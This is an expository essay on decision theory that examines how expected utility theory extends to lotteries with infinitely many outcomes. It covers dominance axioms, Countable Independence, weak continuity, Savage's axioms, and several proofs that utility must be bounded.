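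*Countable additivity, idealization and conceptual realism* explains that Savage did not require countable additivity because he wanted every set of states to have a probability. He noted that no countably additive probability extends the ordinary notion of length to all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, while a finitely additive one does. But dropping countable additivity causes problems even for agents who maximise expected utility. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, lists two known ones, money pumps and indifference between an option and another that is better in every state. The second problem arises in Fishburn's example if we add an outcome with a utility of exactly 1. An agent who maximises expected utility is then indifferent between this outcome and the uniform lottery, although the lottery is certain to give something worse.

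### Lotteries that escape A4c

The counterexample for A4c uses a countably additive lottery. The outcomes are the points from 0 to 1. The agent assigns utility −1 to every point below 1/2 and utility 1 to every other point. It values a lottery by multiplying each point's utility by that point's probability and adding the results. For discrete lotteries, this is expected utility. But a uniform lottery on the upper half of the interval gives every point probability 0, so the agent values it at 0, although its expected utility is 1.

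The agent also values a uniform lottery on the lower half at 0. So the agent is indifferent among a lottery that is certain to give a good point, one that is certain to give a bad point, and a coin toss between a good point and a bad one.

A4b rules this out, because every outcome of the uniform lottery on the upper half is as good as the point 1, so the lottery must be too. A4c allows it, because A4c applies only when every outcome of P is better than some y. In that case y is a bad point and P gives only good ones, so the value of P is between 0 and 1, which is above −1.

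If all lotteries are discrete, A4c is enough. The peeling argument from the first section failed only because the values of the tails could grow without limit. If the agent prefers at least one outcome to another, A4c and closure under countable mixtures keep the values of all lotteries within fixed bounds, so U(P) must equal the expected utility of P.

Without that proviso, A4c has no cases to apply to. Fishburn constructs an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes but prefers some lotteries with infinitely many of these outcomes to getting any one of them for certain. This is like not caring which of infinitely many identical coins you receive, but caring which lottery picks the coin. The construction relies on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, and doesn't give an explicit formula for the agent's values.

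A variation of this example shows that discrete lotteries still need a dominance axiom. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and so on, with u(x) = x. Suppose a lottery gives 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The basic axioms allow the agent to value this lottery at 0, and so to prefer a sure 1 to it, even though it can't give less than 1.

With a suitable dominance axiom, expected utility theory also covers the St. Petersburg game. Fishburn considers an agent whose utility for a change of x dollars in wealth is x/(|x| + 10,000), which always lies between −1 and 1. At a price of $100, the expected utility of playing is slightly negative, so the agent declines. The agent would pay at most just under $13.

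### Countable Independence

The other approach strengthens Independence. Suppose P′ is at least as good as P, and Q′ is at least as good as Q. Independence lets us replace P with P′ in a mixture of P and Q, and then replace Q with Q′, without making the mixture worse. The same procedure works for a mixture of finitely many lotteries. But if a mixture has infinitely many components, we never finish replacing them one at a time, so Independence doesn't guarantee that the new mixture is at least as good as the old one.

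Suppose one lottery gives P₁ with probability p₁, P₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and another gives Q₁, Q₂ and so on with the same probabilities. Countable Independence requires that if each Q is at least as good as the corresponding P, then the mixture of the Qs is at least as good as the mixture of the Ps. If, in addition, some Q with positive probability is strictly better than the corresponding P, then the mixture of the Qs must be strictly better.

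Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, motivates this with an example from Savage. A businessman is considering whether to buy some property. He would want to buy it if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy it without waiting for the result. The reasoning doesn't seem to depend on there being only two candidates. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal. For example, before you look out of the window, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see.

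Countable Independence implies that no discrete lottery is better than all of its outcomes. Suppose P gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and P is better than each of them. Replacing every outcome with P improves each component of the mixture, so the new mixture must be strictly better than the old one. But a mixture whose components are all P is just P, and the old mixture was also P, so P would be better than itself. For the same reason, no discrete lottery is worse than all of its outcomes.

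If we keep the Archimedean axiom, this is nearly enough to establish expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives an affine U, and u must again be bounded, as a later section explains. The value of each tail of a discrete lottery lies between the values of two outcomes in that tail, so the values of the tails are also bounded. The last term in the peeling argument therefore goes to zero, and U(P) equals the expected utility of P.

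The converse also holds. If u is bounded, the expected utility of a countable mixture is the weighted sum of the expected utilities of its components, so improving any component with positive probability increases the sum. If expected utility could be infinite, the sum could stay infinite after such an improvement. So for an agent who ranks all discrete lotteries and satisfies the Archimedean axiom, Countable Independence is equivalent to maximising the expectation of a bounded utility function. Russell credits this result to a 1954 book by the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick and a 1998 handbook chapter by the economist Peter Hammond. Fishburn gives, as an exercise, a version of the Blackwell–Girshick theorem that needs only the strict half of Countable Independence.

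### What the two approaches ask of an agent

Countable Independence implies all of Fishburn's dominance axioms for discrete lotteries. For example, if every outcome of P is better than Q, then replacing each outcome with Q makes the lottery worse and turns it into Q, so P is better than Q. This is stronger than A4a, which concludes only that P is at least as good. Conversely, an agent who satisfies the three basic axioms and A4b for all discrete lotteries maximises the expectation of a bounded utility function, by Theorem 10.3, and therefore satisfies Countable Independence. Given the basic axioms, A4b and Countable Independence therefore allow exactly the same preferences over discrete lotteries.

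For other lotteries, Countable Independence is too weak. A uniform completion date is not a countable mixture of its possible dates, because each date has probability 0, so we can't value the lottery by replacing its outcomes one at a time. The agent who adds up the probabilities of single points satisfies Countable Independence, since the probability of a point under a countable mixture is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the components. So does the agent who adds a bonus for probability that escapes to infinity. Neither maximises expected utility. To justify the integral for the bridge, an agent also needs a dominance axiom, and A4b is enough because the dates have a countably additive distribution.

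Without the Archimedean axiom, Countable Independence is stronger than dominance over outcomes. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values money linearly and ranks gambles with finitely many prizes by their expected payoff. She also prefers any gamble that is certain to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. For every n, the St. Petersburg game dominates a version that stops paying after toss n, which is worth n dollars, so Lin prefers the game to any finite sum of money. Her preferences satisfy A4b but violate the Archimedean axiom, since even a one in a million chance to play is worth more to her than a fortune. They also violate Countable Independence, because she prefers the game to every prize it can pay.

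This also means that nothing Lin could pay for a ticket is a fair price. Any finite sum is too little, and a painting that she values above every finite sum is too much, because the game is certain to pay a finite sum. Russell and Isaacs show that Countable Independence excludes all such cases. For agents who satisfy it, every discrete lottery is worth exactly as much as some sure outcome, if we allow idealised outcomes that fill the gaps between real ones, such as a coin worth a sixth of a dollar.

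### Countable Independence without the Archimedean axiom

Russell works out which preferences satisfy Countable Independence when some lotteries may be infinitely better than others. In a simple example, Maggie may go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain. She compares lotteries by the probability of the aquarium and considers the probability of the park only to break ties. Representing the value of a lottery for her takes a pair of numbers instead of one.

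Russell's theorem generalises this. If an agent ranks all discrete lotteries, with ties allowed, the ranking satisfies Countable Independence if and only if we can represent each outcome by a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two lotteries, we compare their expectations for the first number in the sequence, then the second, and so on, and the lottery with the higher expectation at the first place where they differ ranks higher. Some preferences need infinite sequences, and some need sequences that continue even after infinitely many places. If we add the Archimedean axiom, one number is enough, which gives bounded real-valued utility.

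So Countable Independence allows infinite differences in value, but restricts how they can be ordered. Suppose each of the outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is infinitely better than the one before it, relative to some baseline such as staying at home, and a lottery gives each of them a positive probability. The chance of x₂ alone makes the lottery better than x₁, the chance of x₃ alone makes it better than x₂, and so on. The lottery would then be better than all of its outcomes, which Countable Independence forbids. The axiom does allow an infinite sequence in the other direction. An agent may care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the next day's, but may not care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's.

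A similar limit applies to finite differences in value. No infinite sequence of lotteries may have each one at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. Given the ordinary Independence axiom, this condition is equivalent to Countable Independence. It has to apply to lotteries as well as outcomes, because in an example from Russell and Isaacs, some sequence of lotteries keeps doubling in value although no sequence of outcomes does. They find the resulting theory surprising and don't claim that it has direct intuitive support. Their case for it rests on the arguments for Countable Independence.

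## What follows if preferences must be continuous?

A third way to extend expected utility is to approximate infinite lotteries with simple ones. If a sequence of simple lotteries converges to an infinite lottery, and the agent's preferences don't jump at the limit, then the values of the simple lotteries determine the value of the infinite one. This requires a definition of convergence. The usual choice is weak convergence, which restricts preferences much more than it first seems to.

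### When two lotteries are close

A lottery over sums of money is like a kilogram of sand spread along a line, where the fraction of the sand at each point is the probability of winning that sum. Under weak convergence, a change to the lottery is small if it moves a lot of sand a short distance, as when a sure $100 becomes a sure $100.01. A change is also small if it moves a few grains any distance at all, as when a sure $100 becomes a lottery that gives $1 billion with probability one in a million and $100 otherwise.

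The lotteries P₁, P₂, … converge weakly to P if, for every bounded continuous function f, the expectation of f under Pₙ converges to its expectation under P. Moving probability a short distance changes the expectation only a little because f is continuous, and moving a small amount of probability any distance changes it only a little because f is bounded. The probabilities of individual sums don't have to converge to their probabilities under P. For example, a sure gain of 1/n dollars converges to a sure gain of zero, although no lottery in the sequence has any chance of giving exactly zero.

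Weak continuity requires these limits to preserve preferences. If every Pₙ is at least as good as Q, then so is P, and if every Pₙ is at most as good as Q, then so is P.

### How weak continuity differs from the Archimedean axiom

Economists use "continuity" for several conditions, as Uyanik and Khan (2021) explain in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*. The Archimedean axiom varies only the weights in a mixture of two fixed lotteries, so it needs a notion of closeness only for numbers between 0 and 1. Weak continuity needs a notion of closeness for the lotteries themselves.

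Weak continuity implies the Archimedean axiom, as Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) show in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*. Suppose P is better than Q and Q is better than R. As α shrinks to zero, the mixture (1 − α)P + αR converges weakly to P. If all these mixtures were at most as good as Q, then by continuity P would be too, contradicting the assumption. So some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and a matching argument gives a mixture that is worse than Q.

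The Archimedean axiom does not imply weak continuity. Fishburn's agent accepts a small enough chance of execution to get $2 instead of $1. The Archimedean axiom requires some acceptable chance for each terrible fate, but if the fates get worse without end, the acceptable chances may shrink toward zero. Weak continuity rules this out. Suppose that for every n there is a fate so bad that a 1/n chance of it makes $2 worse than a sure $1. The lotteries that give the nth fate with probability 1/n, and $2 otherwise, converge to a sure $2. Each of them is worse than $1, so by weak continuity $2 would be at most as good as $1, which contradicts the agent's preference for $2. There must therefore be a single probability, greater than zero, at which the agent would accept a chance of any fate, however bad, for the extra dollar.

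### Grandmont's theorem

In 1972 the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont showed what weak continuity adds to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the outcomes have distances between them, as sums of money or dates do (technically, they form a separable metric space), and the agent ranks all countably additive lotteries over them. The preferences then satisfy weak order, Independence and weak continuity if and only if the agent maximises the expectation of a continuous, bounded utility function u.

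The first part of the proof is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which applies because weak continuity implies the Archimedean axiom. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove the theorem geometrically. They take the difference P − Q for every pair with P better than Q, and show that the positive multiples of these differences form a convex cone that doesn't contain zero. A plane through zero with the whole cone on one side then gives the affine functional U.

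The second part shows that U is an expectation. Grandmont used functional analysis, but Hosoya (2023) gives a more elementary argument in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*. Every lottery is the weak limit of simple lotteries, for which U is already the expected utility. If u is continuous and bounded, the expected utilities of the simple lotteries converge to that of the limit, so an agent with weakly continuous preferences must rank the limit by its expected utility.

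The official's uniform lottery over completion dates for Fishburn's bridge can be approximated by one that gives the dates 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 equal probability. With the same utility function as before, the expected utility is about −7.92 for these three dates, −7.98 for six evenly spaced dates and −7.999 for thirty. These simple lotteries converge weakly to the uniform one, so if preferences are continuous, the uniform lottery's value must be −8, and no separate dominance axiom is necessary here.

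### Why utility must be bounded

Suppose u has no upper bound. Give the status quo utility 0, and for every n choose an outcome xₙ with utility n. Let Pₙ give xₙ with probability 1/n and the status quo otherwise. The expected utility of every Pₙ is (1/n) × n = 1. But for any bounded function f, the expectation under Pₙ is

(1 − 1/n) f(status quo) + (1/n) f(xₙ),

and since f(xₙ) can't exceed a fixed limit, the second term goes to zero. The lotteries therefore converge weakly to the status quo, whose utility is 0.

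Let Q be a coin toss between x₁ and the status quo, which has an expected utility of 1/2. Every Pₙ is better than Q, so weak continuity requires the status quo to be at least as good as Q, which is false. The same argument with outcomes of utility −n shows that u has a lower bound.

The problem arises for an agent who values money linearly. To this agent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 is worth $1, and so is a 1 in a million chance of $1 million, and so on, but the limit of these gambles is worth nothing. Fishburn's bounded utility function x/(|x| + 10,000) avoids this drop. The first gamble has an expected utility of 1/11,000 and the second 1/1,010,000, so the values shrink to zero along with the probabilities.

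Every Pₙ has two possible outcomes, so the argument applies even to an agent who ranks only simple lotteries. Objecting that nobody will ever face a lottery with infinitely many prizes therefore doesn't answer it. The argument also doesn't depend on which outcomes we regard as close to each other, because it uses only the fact that f is bounded.

### Continuity within limits

Hosoya thinks this makes Grandmont's theorem too strong for ordinary economics. The standard utility functions for positive sums of money are (x^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where θ > 0 measures aversion to risk, or log x when θ is 1. All of them are unbounded. Utility rises without limit as wealth grows if θ is less than 1, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero if θ is more than 1, and does both if θ is 1. Economists therefore can't justify these functions by assuming weak continuity.

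Hosoya proposes a weaker axiom, sequential continuity. It requires a sequence of closed sets of outcomes, each inside the interior of the next, that together include every outcome. Preferences must be weakly continuous among lotteries confined to any one of these sets, but need not be weakly continuous over all lotteries. For positive sums of money, the nth set could be all sums from 1/n dollars to n dollars. The lotteries that ruled out unbounded utility give ever larger prizes, so no single set contains all the prizes, and the axiom puts no condition on the lotteries' limit.

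Hosoya proves that preferences over simple lotteries satisfy Independence and sequential continuity if and only if the agent maximises the expectation of a continuous utility function, which may be unbounded. The result extends to lotteries with compact support. If payoffs are positive sums of money, these are the lotteries whose payoffs all lie between two fixed positive amounts. They include a uniform distribution between $10 and $20, but not the St. Petersburg game or the life insurance policy that pays $100 on every birthday. Hosoya accepts the restriction as unavoidable, since without it the expectation of an unbounded utility function may not exist.

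Another approach keeps some of these lotteries by redefining closeness. We choose a continuous weight function ψ ≥ 1 and admit only lotteries under which ψ has a finite expectation. Lotteries now converge only if the expectations converge for every continuous function that grows no faster than a multiple of ψ. For example, let ψ(x) be the larger of 1 and |x|. Under a 1/n chance of $n, the expectation of ψ is 2 − 1/n, which converges to 2, but under the status quo, a sure $0, it is 1. These lotteries therefore no longer converge to the status quo, and an agent who values money linearly can be continuous. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that Independence and this kind of continuity give an expected utility representation whose utility function u satisfies |u| ≤ Cψ for some constant C.

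But this only raises the limit on how fast utility can grow. As n grows, a 1/n² chance of $n still converges to the status quo, so the axiom excludes an agent whose utility is x². Admitting that agent requires a faster-growing ψ. Hosoya finds an approach like this "a little odd", because the definition of closeness then depends on the utility function that the axioms were meant to produce.

### Stochastic dominance instead of continuity

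Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, do not use any notion of closeness between lotteries. Their outcomes are the numbers in some interval, such as sums of money, and they replace continuity with the requirement that preferences respect first-order stochastic dominance. This means that if, for every sum, P gives at least as high a chance as Q of paying that sum or more, then P must be at least as good as Q.

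Their Theorem 1.2 concerns an agent who ranks all countably additive lotteries on the interval. If the agent's preferences satisfy the three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respect stochastic dominance, the agent maximises the expectation of a bounded utility function that never decreases as the sum grows.

Like Fishburn's, the proof bounds U(P) between two estimates, but it divides the range of sums into intervals instead of the range of utilities. Moving all the probability in each interval to its lower end gives a simple lottery that P dominates, and moving it to the upper end gives one that dominates P. As the intervals get narrower, both estimates converge to the expected utility of P. If u jumps at certain sums, Delbaen and colleagues put interval endpoints at the large jumps and handle any probability concentrated there separately.

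On an unbounded interval, the proof must also show that a small probability of extreme outcomes can't change U(P) much, which requires u to be bounded. If u had no upper bound, the agent would have to rank a game like Menger's, which dominates every version of itself that stops paying after finitely many tosses. The game's value would then have to exceed every real number, but U takes only real values.

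The theorem allows utility functions that weak continuity rules out. One example is an agent who ranks lotteries by the probability of not losing money, with utility 0 for any loss and 1 for zero or any gain. Sure losses of one cent, a tenth of a cent, a hundredth of a cent and so on converge to no loss, but the utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. The agent still maximises expected utility, but no sure sum is exactly as good to it as a coin toss between winning and losing $5.

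Delbaen and colleagues allow unbounded utility by having the agent rank only lotteries with compact support. The same axioms then give an expected utility whose u never decreases. On this set, Delbaen and colleagues can also strengthen dominance so that the agent never prefers a lottery that is riskier without offering more. Then u is continuous and concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and every lottery is as good as some sure sum. The restriction matters here because a concave u that never decreases, defined over all gains and losses, must fall without limit as losses grow unless it is constant.

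The most general version uses a weight function ψ again, this time only to determine which lotteries the agent ranks. If the agent ranks every lottery under which ψ has a finite expectation, u can be unbounded but can't grow faster than a multiple of ψ. With ψ(x) = 1 + √x for sums from zero upward, an agent with Cramer's square-root utility can rank the original St. Petersburg game, but not the game with prizes of 4ⁿ dollars, because ψ has an infinite expectation there.

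The result can fail if the set of lotteries is restricted arbitrarily. In one of their examples, the agent ranks lotteries over positive sums by multiplying the probability of winning at least t dollars by t² and letting t go to infinity. The set contains only lotteries for which this limit exists and is finite. The limit is affine and respects stochastic dominance, but it is 0 for every sure sum, so u is 0 everywhere. A lottery that pays at least t dollars with probability 1/t², for every t above 1, has the value 1. The agent therefore prefers it to every sum it can pay, because the agent cares only about how slowly the chances of enormous prizes shrink. This can't happen if the set includes every lottery with a finite expected payoff. One such lottery pays at least t dollars with probability 1/t^1.5, for every t above 1. For every k, it dominates a lottery that the agent values at k, so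 no real number is large enough to be its value.

Spinu and Wakker show that all three results follow from a more general 1975 theorem by Fishburn, which doesn't require outcomes to be numbers.

### Is continuity a demand of reason?

Many economists have regarded continuity as a mathematical convenience. Delbaen and colleagues agree that weak continuity is mainly technical, and conclude that it is a poor condition to impose on a rational agent. They view the Archimedean axiom more favourably because, although it is no easier to test, it has some appeal as a principle, since it concerns only mixtures of two alternatives.

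Even the Archimedean axiom has critics, who think that a small gain never justifies any risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, considers someone who, under certainty, aims to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, this person can't accept the axiom in easy cases and also keep the critics' intuition about catastrophes. This is a good reply to critics who want to make an exception for catastrophes alone, but it doesn't support weak continuity, because the acceptable probability could still differ from one catastrophe to another.

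Spinu and Wakker support the attempt to do without continuity, but they doubt Kenneth Arrow and Jacques Drèze's suggestion that the axiom is "merely technical". They argue that its observable content is unclear once an agent also satisfies other axioms. No finite list of choices can violate continuity alone, because a violation involves an infinite sequence, but continuity can have consequences for behaviour when combined with other axioms. Uyanik and Khan describe a 1971 theorem of David Schmeidler's. If the set of options is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces, then an agent who has continuous and transitive preferences and isn't indifferent to everything must be able to rank every pair of options, even though this isn't assumed.

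The economist Lasse Mononen finds a similar effect for lotteries. If an agent compares lotteries by cancelling the outcomes they have in common, and its preferences are continuous under weak convergence, then it maximises expected utility. This excludes prospect theory, a serious theory of how people choose. For example, suppose an agent treats every 10% chance as if it were 15%. It then values a lottery over ten slightly different prizes just below $100, each with a 10% chance, at about one and a half times as much as a sure $100. This remains true however close to $100 the prizes get, so the agent's preferences are not continuous.

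Continuity is not the only route to expected utility. *Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity* (Bauch, 2026) replaces it with a geometric axiom that neither implies the Archimedean axiom nor follows from it. With three prizes, it is enough that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries.

Weak continuity requires two things, each with a different justification. The first is that outcomes close to each other be almost equally good. This seems reasonable for $100 and $100.01, but a tenant who will be evicted for paying a cent less than $500 has good reason to care about that cent. One could reply that "$499.99 and eviction" isn't close to "$500 and a home". This saves the axiom, but only by making closeness depend on the agent's preferences.

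Weak continuity also requires that a small enough chance of anything, however good or bad, make almost no difference. The proof that u is bounded rests entirely on this substantive requirement. Among agents who maximise the expectation of a continuous u, weak continuity holds exactly when u is bounded, so anyone who doubts that utility must be bounded has the same reason to doubt the axiom. Stochastic dominance is a much better premise, because it is hard to defend preferring a lottery that gives a lower chance of reaching every sum. But it bounds utility only for an agent who must rank every countably additive lottery. An agent who ranks only lotteries with compact support can satisfy stochastic dominance with unbounded utility.

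## Which assumptions force utility to be bounded?

Weak continuity is a demanding axiom that forces utility to be bounded even if the agent ranks only simple lotteries. If the agent also ranks lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, much weaker assumptions are enough to bound utility. The usual proof builds a game like St. Petersburg from outcomes that keep getting better, then shows that the agent can't rank the game coherently.

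### The St. Petersburg lottery with a finite value

Suppose u has no upper bound, and choose outcomes with utilities 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and gets the outcome with utility 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. The expected utility is infinite. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a real number to every lottery the agent ranks, so this lottery has some finite value c. The theorem doesn't specify c, so suppose c = 10.

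Because U is affine, we can split the lottery into the results of the first k tosses and the tail Tₖ, which is what remains if the first k tosses all land tails. Each of the first k results adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the value, and the tail has probability 1/2ᵏ, so

c = k + (1/2ᵏ) × U(Tₖ), and therefore U(Tₖ) = 2ᵏ(c − k).

With c = 10, this formula gives the following values.

| Tosses removed (k) | Value of the tail | Worst prize left in the tail |
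|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 160 | 64 |
| 8 | 512 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 11 | −2,048 | 4,096 |

After nine tosses, the agent values the tail less than the worst prize in it. After eleven tosses, the agent values the tail at −2,048, although every prize in it is worth at least 4,096. The agent would therefore rather have an outcome of utility 0 than the tail.

A larger c only moves the problem to a larger k. The tail is worth less than its worst prize whenever k > c − 2, so if c is a million, this first happens at k = 999,999.

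### Fishburn's proof

The three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow these preferences, but even A4c, the weakest of Fishburn's dominance axioms, rules them out. It requires that if a lottery is certain to give an outcome better than y, the lottery is at least as good as y. T₁₁ is certain to give an outcome better than the one with utility 2, so its value must be at least 2.

Lemma 10.5 in Fishburn's textbook makes this a general proof:

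1. Suppose u has no upper bound. Then for every n there is an outcome xₙ with a utility of at least 2ⁿ.
2. By closure under countable mixtures, the agent ranks the lottery L that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4 and so on. For the same reason, the agent ranks every tail Tₙ, which gives xₙ₊₁ with probability 1/2, xₙ₊₂ with probability 1/4 and so on.
3. Because U is affine, U(L) = ½u(x₁) + … + (1/2ⁿ)u(xₙ) + (1/2ⁿ)U(Tₙ). Each of the first n terms is at least 1, so U(L) ≥ n + (1/2ⁿ)U(Tₙ).
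4. Choose any outcome y. The utilities of the outcomes xₙ grow without limit, so from some point on they are all better than y. By A4c, U(Tₙ) is then at least u(y).
5. So U(L) ≥ n + u(y)/2ⁿ for every large n. The right-hand side grows without limit, but U(L) is a real number, which is a contradiction.

The same argument, applied to ever worse outcomes and using the half of A4c that covers them, shows that u is bounded below. Fishburn also repeats the construction with lotteries in place of outcomes to show that U itself is bounded, a result he needs for his theorem on discrete lotteries.

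### What the proof uses

The proof requires a real-valued affine U, which the three basic axioms guarantee, along with closure under countable mixtures, A4c, and an agent who ranks sure outcomes. It doesn't require countable additivity or any notion of closeness between lotteries. It doesn't require closure under conditioning either, because closure under countable mixtures provides the tails. Countable Independence implies A4c for discrete lotteries, so the lemma also applies to an agent who satisfies Countable Independence and the Archimedean axiom.

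Without A4c, utility can be unbounded, as it is for Fishburn's agent with u(x) = x, who values some infinite lotteries at 0. Dropping the Archimedean axiom also allows unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs's Lin, for example, values money linearly and prefers the St. Petersburg game to any finite sum. Both agents' unbounded utility comes with strange preferences about particular lotteries.

Closure under countable mixtures determines which lotteries an agent must rank, while the other axioms restrict how the agent ranks them. An agent who values money linearly and ranks only simple lotteries, by their expected payoff, satisfies the three basic axioms and all of Fishburn's dominance axioms, yet has unbounded utility. The same is true of an agent who ranks every countably additive lottery with a finite expected payoff. Both sets of lotteries contain every mixture of any two of their members,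 which is the only closure the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

Neither set contains the St. Petersburg game, which is a countable mixture of guaranteed amounts of money, so neither is closed under countable mixtures. Each of the dominance axioms, from the weakest to the strongest, forces utility to be bounded if the set of lotteries is closed in this way, and none of them does otherwise.

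The proof works for any discrete lottery that has infinite expected utility and gives only outcomes better than some fixed y, not only one with probabilities 1/2ⁿ. The contribution of the first n outcomes grows without bound as n increases, and A4c prevents the tail from cancelling it. So an agent who satisfies the basic axioms and A4c can't rank even one such lottery together with its tails. Closure requires the agent to rank them, so anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility has a reason to ask whether an agent may refuse to rank some countable mixtures.

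### Savage's axiom P7

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's ranking of acts. An act is any function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. For example, buying a lottery ticket is an act that gives a fortune in some states and a worthless piece of paper in the others.

Savage's first six axioms, P1 to P6, imply that the agent assigns a unique probability to every event and maximises expected utility among acts with finitely many consequences. The two that matter here are P2 and P6. Under P2, which is part of what Savage called the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they have the same consequence. P6 plays the role of the Archimedean axiom. If g is better than f, then for any given consequence x the agent can divide the states into finitely many events,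 each so unlikely that changing either act to x on one of these events leaves g better than f. The division may depend on x.

Axiom P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences. If, given an event A, an agent prefers every consequence that act g could have in A to act f, then the agent must not prefer f to g given A. Likewise, if the agent prefers f to every such consequence, the agent must not prefer g to f given A. For example, someone who prefers every dish a restaurant might serve tonight to cooking at home must not prefer cooking at home to letting the chef choose.

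If the chef has only finitely many dishes, this already follows from the other axioms, because one dish is the worst, cooking at home is worse than that dish, and the chef's choice is at least as good as it. P7 adds something only if g has infinitely many possible consequences.

Savage's seven axioms force utility to be bounded, but when he wrote the book he thought they allowed unbounded utility. He therefore stated his theorem only for bounded acts, whose consequences have utilities between two fixed numbers. If u is bounded, every act is bounded, so the theorem covers all acts. According to Fishburn, the mistake was discovered some years later, during work on the dominance theorems in Fishburn's textbook.

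None of Savage's seven axioms mentions infinite mixtures, which may be why it was easy to miss that they force utility to be bounded. Savage defines an act as any assignment of consequences to states, so the agent must rank acts like the St. Petersburg game as long as there are events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism* (Liu 2020) describes how Savage considered assuming that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. Savage wrote that one might fairly call this "flagrantly ad hoc", though it would hold for anyone firmly convinced that some coin is fair. Axiom P6 makes the assumption unnecessary because, together with the other axioms, it implies that any event of positive probability can be split into two equally probable halves, and each half into two more, without end.

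### Why Savage's axioms bound utility

The proof, which Fishburn says is essentially Savage's own, compares two acts. Suppose u has no upper bound. Let B₁, B₂, B₃, … be mutually exclusive events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Let f be the act that gives xₙ if Bₙ occurs, where xₙ has utility at least 2ⁿ.

We first show that f is better than every consequence x. Suppose we cap f at some consequence y, replacing every consequence better than y with y. The capped act has finitely many consequences, so the agent ranks it by expected utility. If y is good enough, that expected utility is greater than u(x), so the capped act is better than x. By P7, f is at least as good as the capped act, because wherever the two differ, f gives something better than y. So f is better than x.

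Now let g be the same as f, except that on B₁ it gives some z that is better than x₁. The same argument shows that g is also better than every consequence. Since f is better than everything g might give, P7 implies that f is at least as good as g. Likewise, g is at least as good as f, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

But g gives something better than f with probability 1/2 and the same as f otherwise, so the agent must prefer g. This is a contradiction, so u must have an upper bound. A matching argument gives a lower bound.

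Unlike Fishburn's lemma, this proof never assigns a value to f, so it also covers an agent who says that f is infinitely valuable, since such an agent must still choose between f and g. But it uses P7, a stronger dominance axiom than A4c. A4c compares a lottery only with sure outcomes, while P7 also compares two acts that both have infinitely many consequences.

Savage's axioms would still force utility to be bounded if we added countable additivity, because the proof works equally well with it. Savage required only finite additivity, on the grounds that no countably additive probability extends length to every set of real numbers. Liu argues that this reason was inconclusive, because whether such a probability exists depends on which axioms of set theory we accept.

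Without P7, the remaining six axioms allow u to be unbounded, but they do not guarantee that the agent ranks acts with infinitely many consequences by expected utility.

### A contradiction without a utility function

Fishburn's proof needs a real-valued U, and Savage's needs a complete and transitive ranking of acts. In 2022 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, published a proof that assumes neither. It uses only a relation "worse than" between lotteries, with three properties:

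- Antisymmetry: if A is worse than B, then B is not worse than A. In particular, no lottery is worse than itself.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where X₀ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₁, X₁ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, X₂ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₃, and so on.
- Dominance: if two countable mixtures have the same probabilities, and each component of the first is worse than the corresponding component of the second, then the first mixture is worse than the second.

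Under the second property, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. Utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would satisfy it, but the property is stated only in terms of preferences. Dominance follows from Countable Independence and is weaker, because it applies only when every component gets better.

Now consider the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + …

Half the probability is on X₀. We can share this half among the other outcomes, so that each of them is paired with an equal probability of X₀:

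L = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

This is the same lottery, because X₀ has a total probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ still has ¼, X₂ still has ⅛, and so on.

Both lines are mixtures with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so we can compare them one component at a time. X₀ is worse than ½X₀ + ½X₁, X₁ is worse than ½X₀ + ½X₂, X₂ is worse than ½X₀ + ½X₃, and so on. By Dominance, the first mixture is worse than the second. But both mixtures are L, so L is worse than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

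The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1, so every grouping gives the same distribution. It never adds up utilities. Rearranging an infinite sum of utilities can change its value, as it did for the lottery with alternating gains and losses, whose expectation was undefined.

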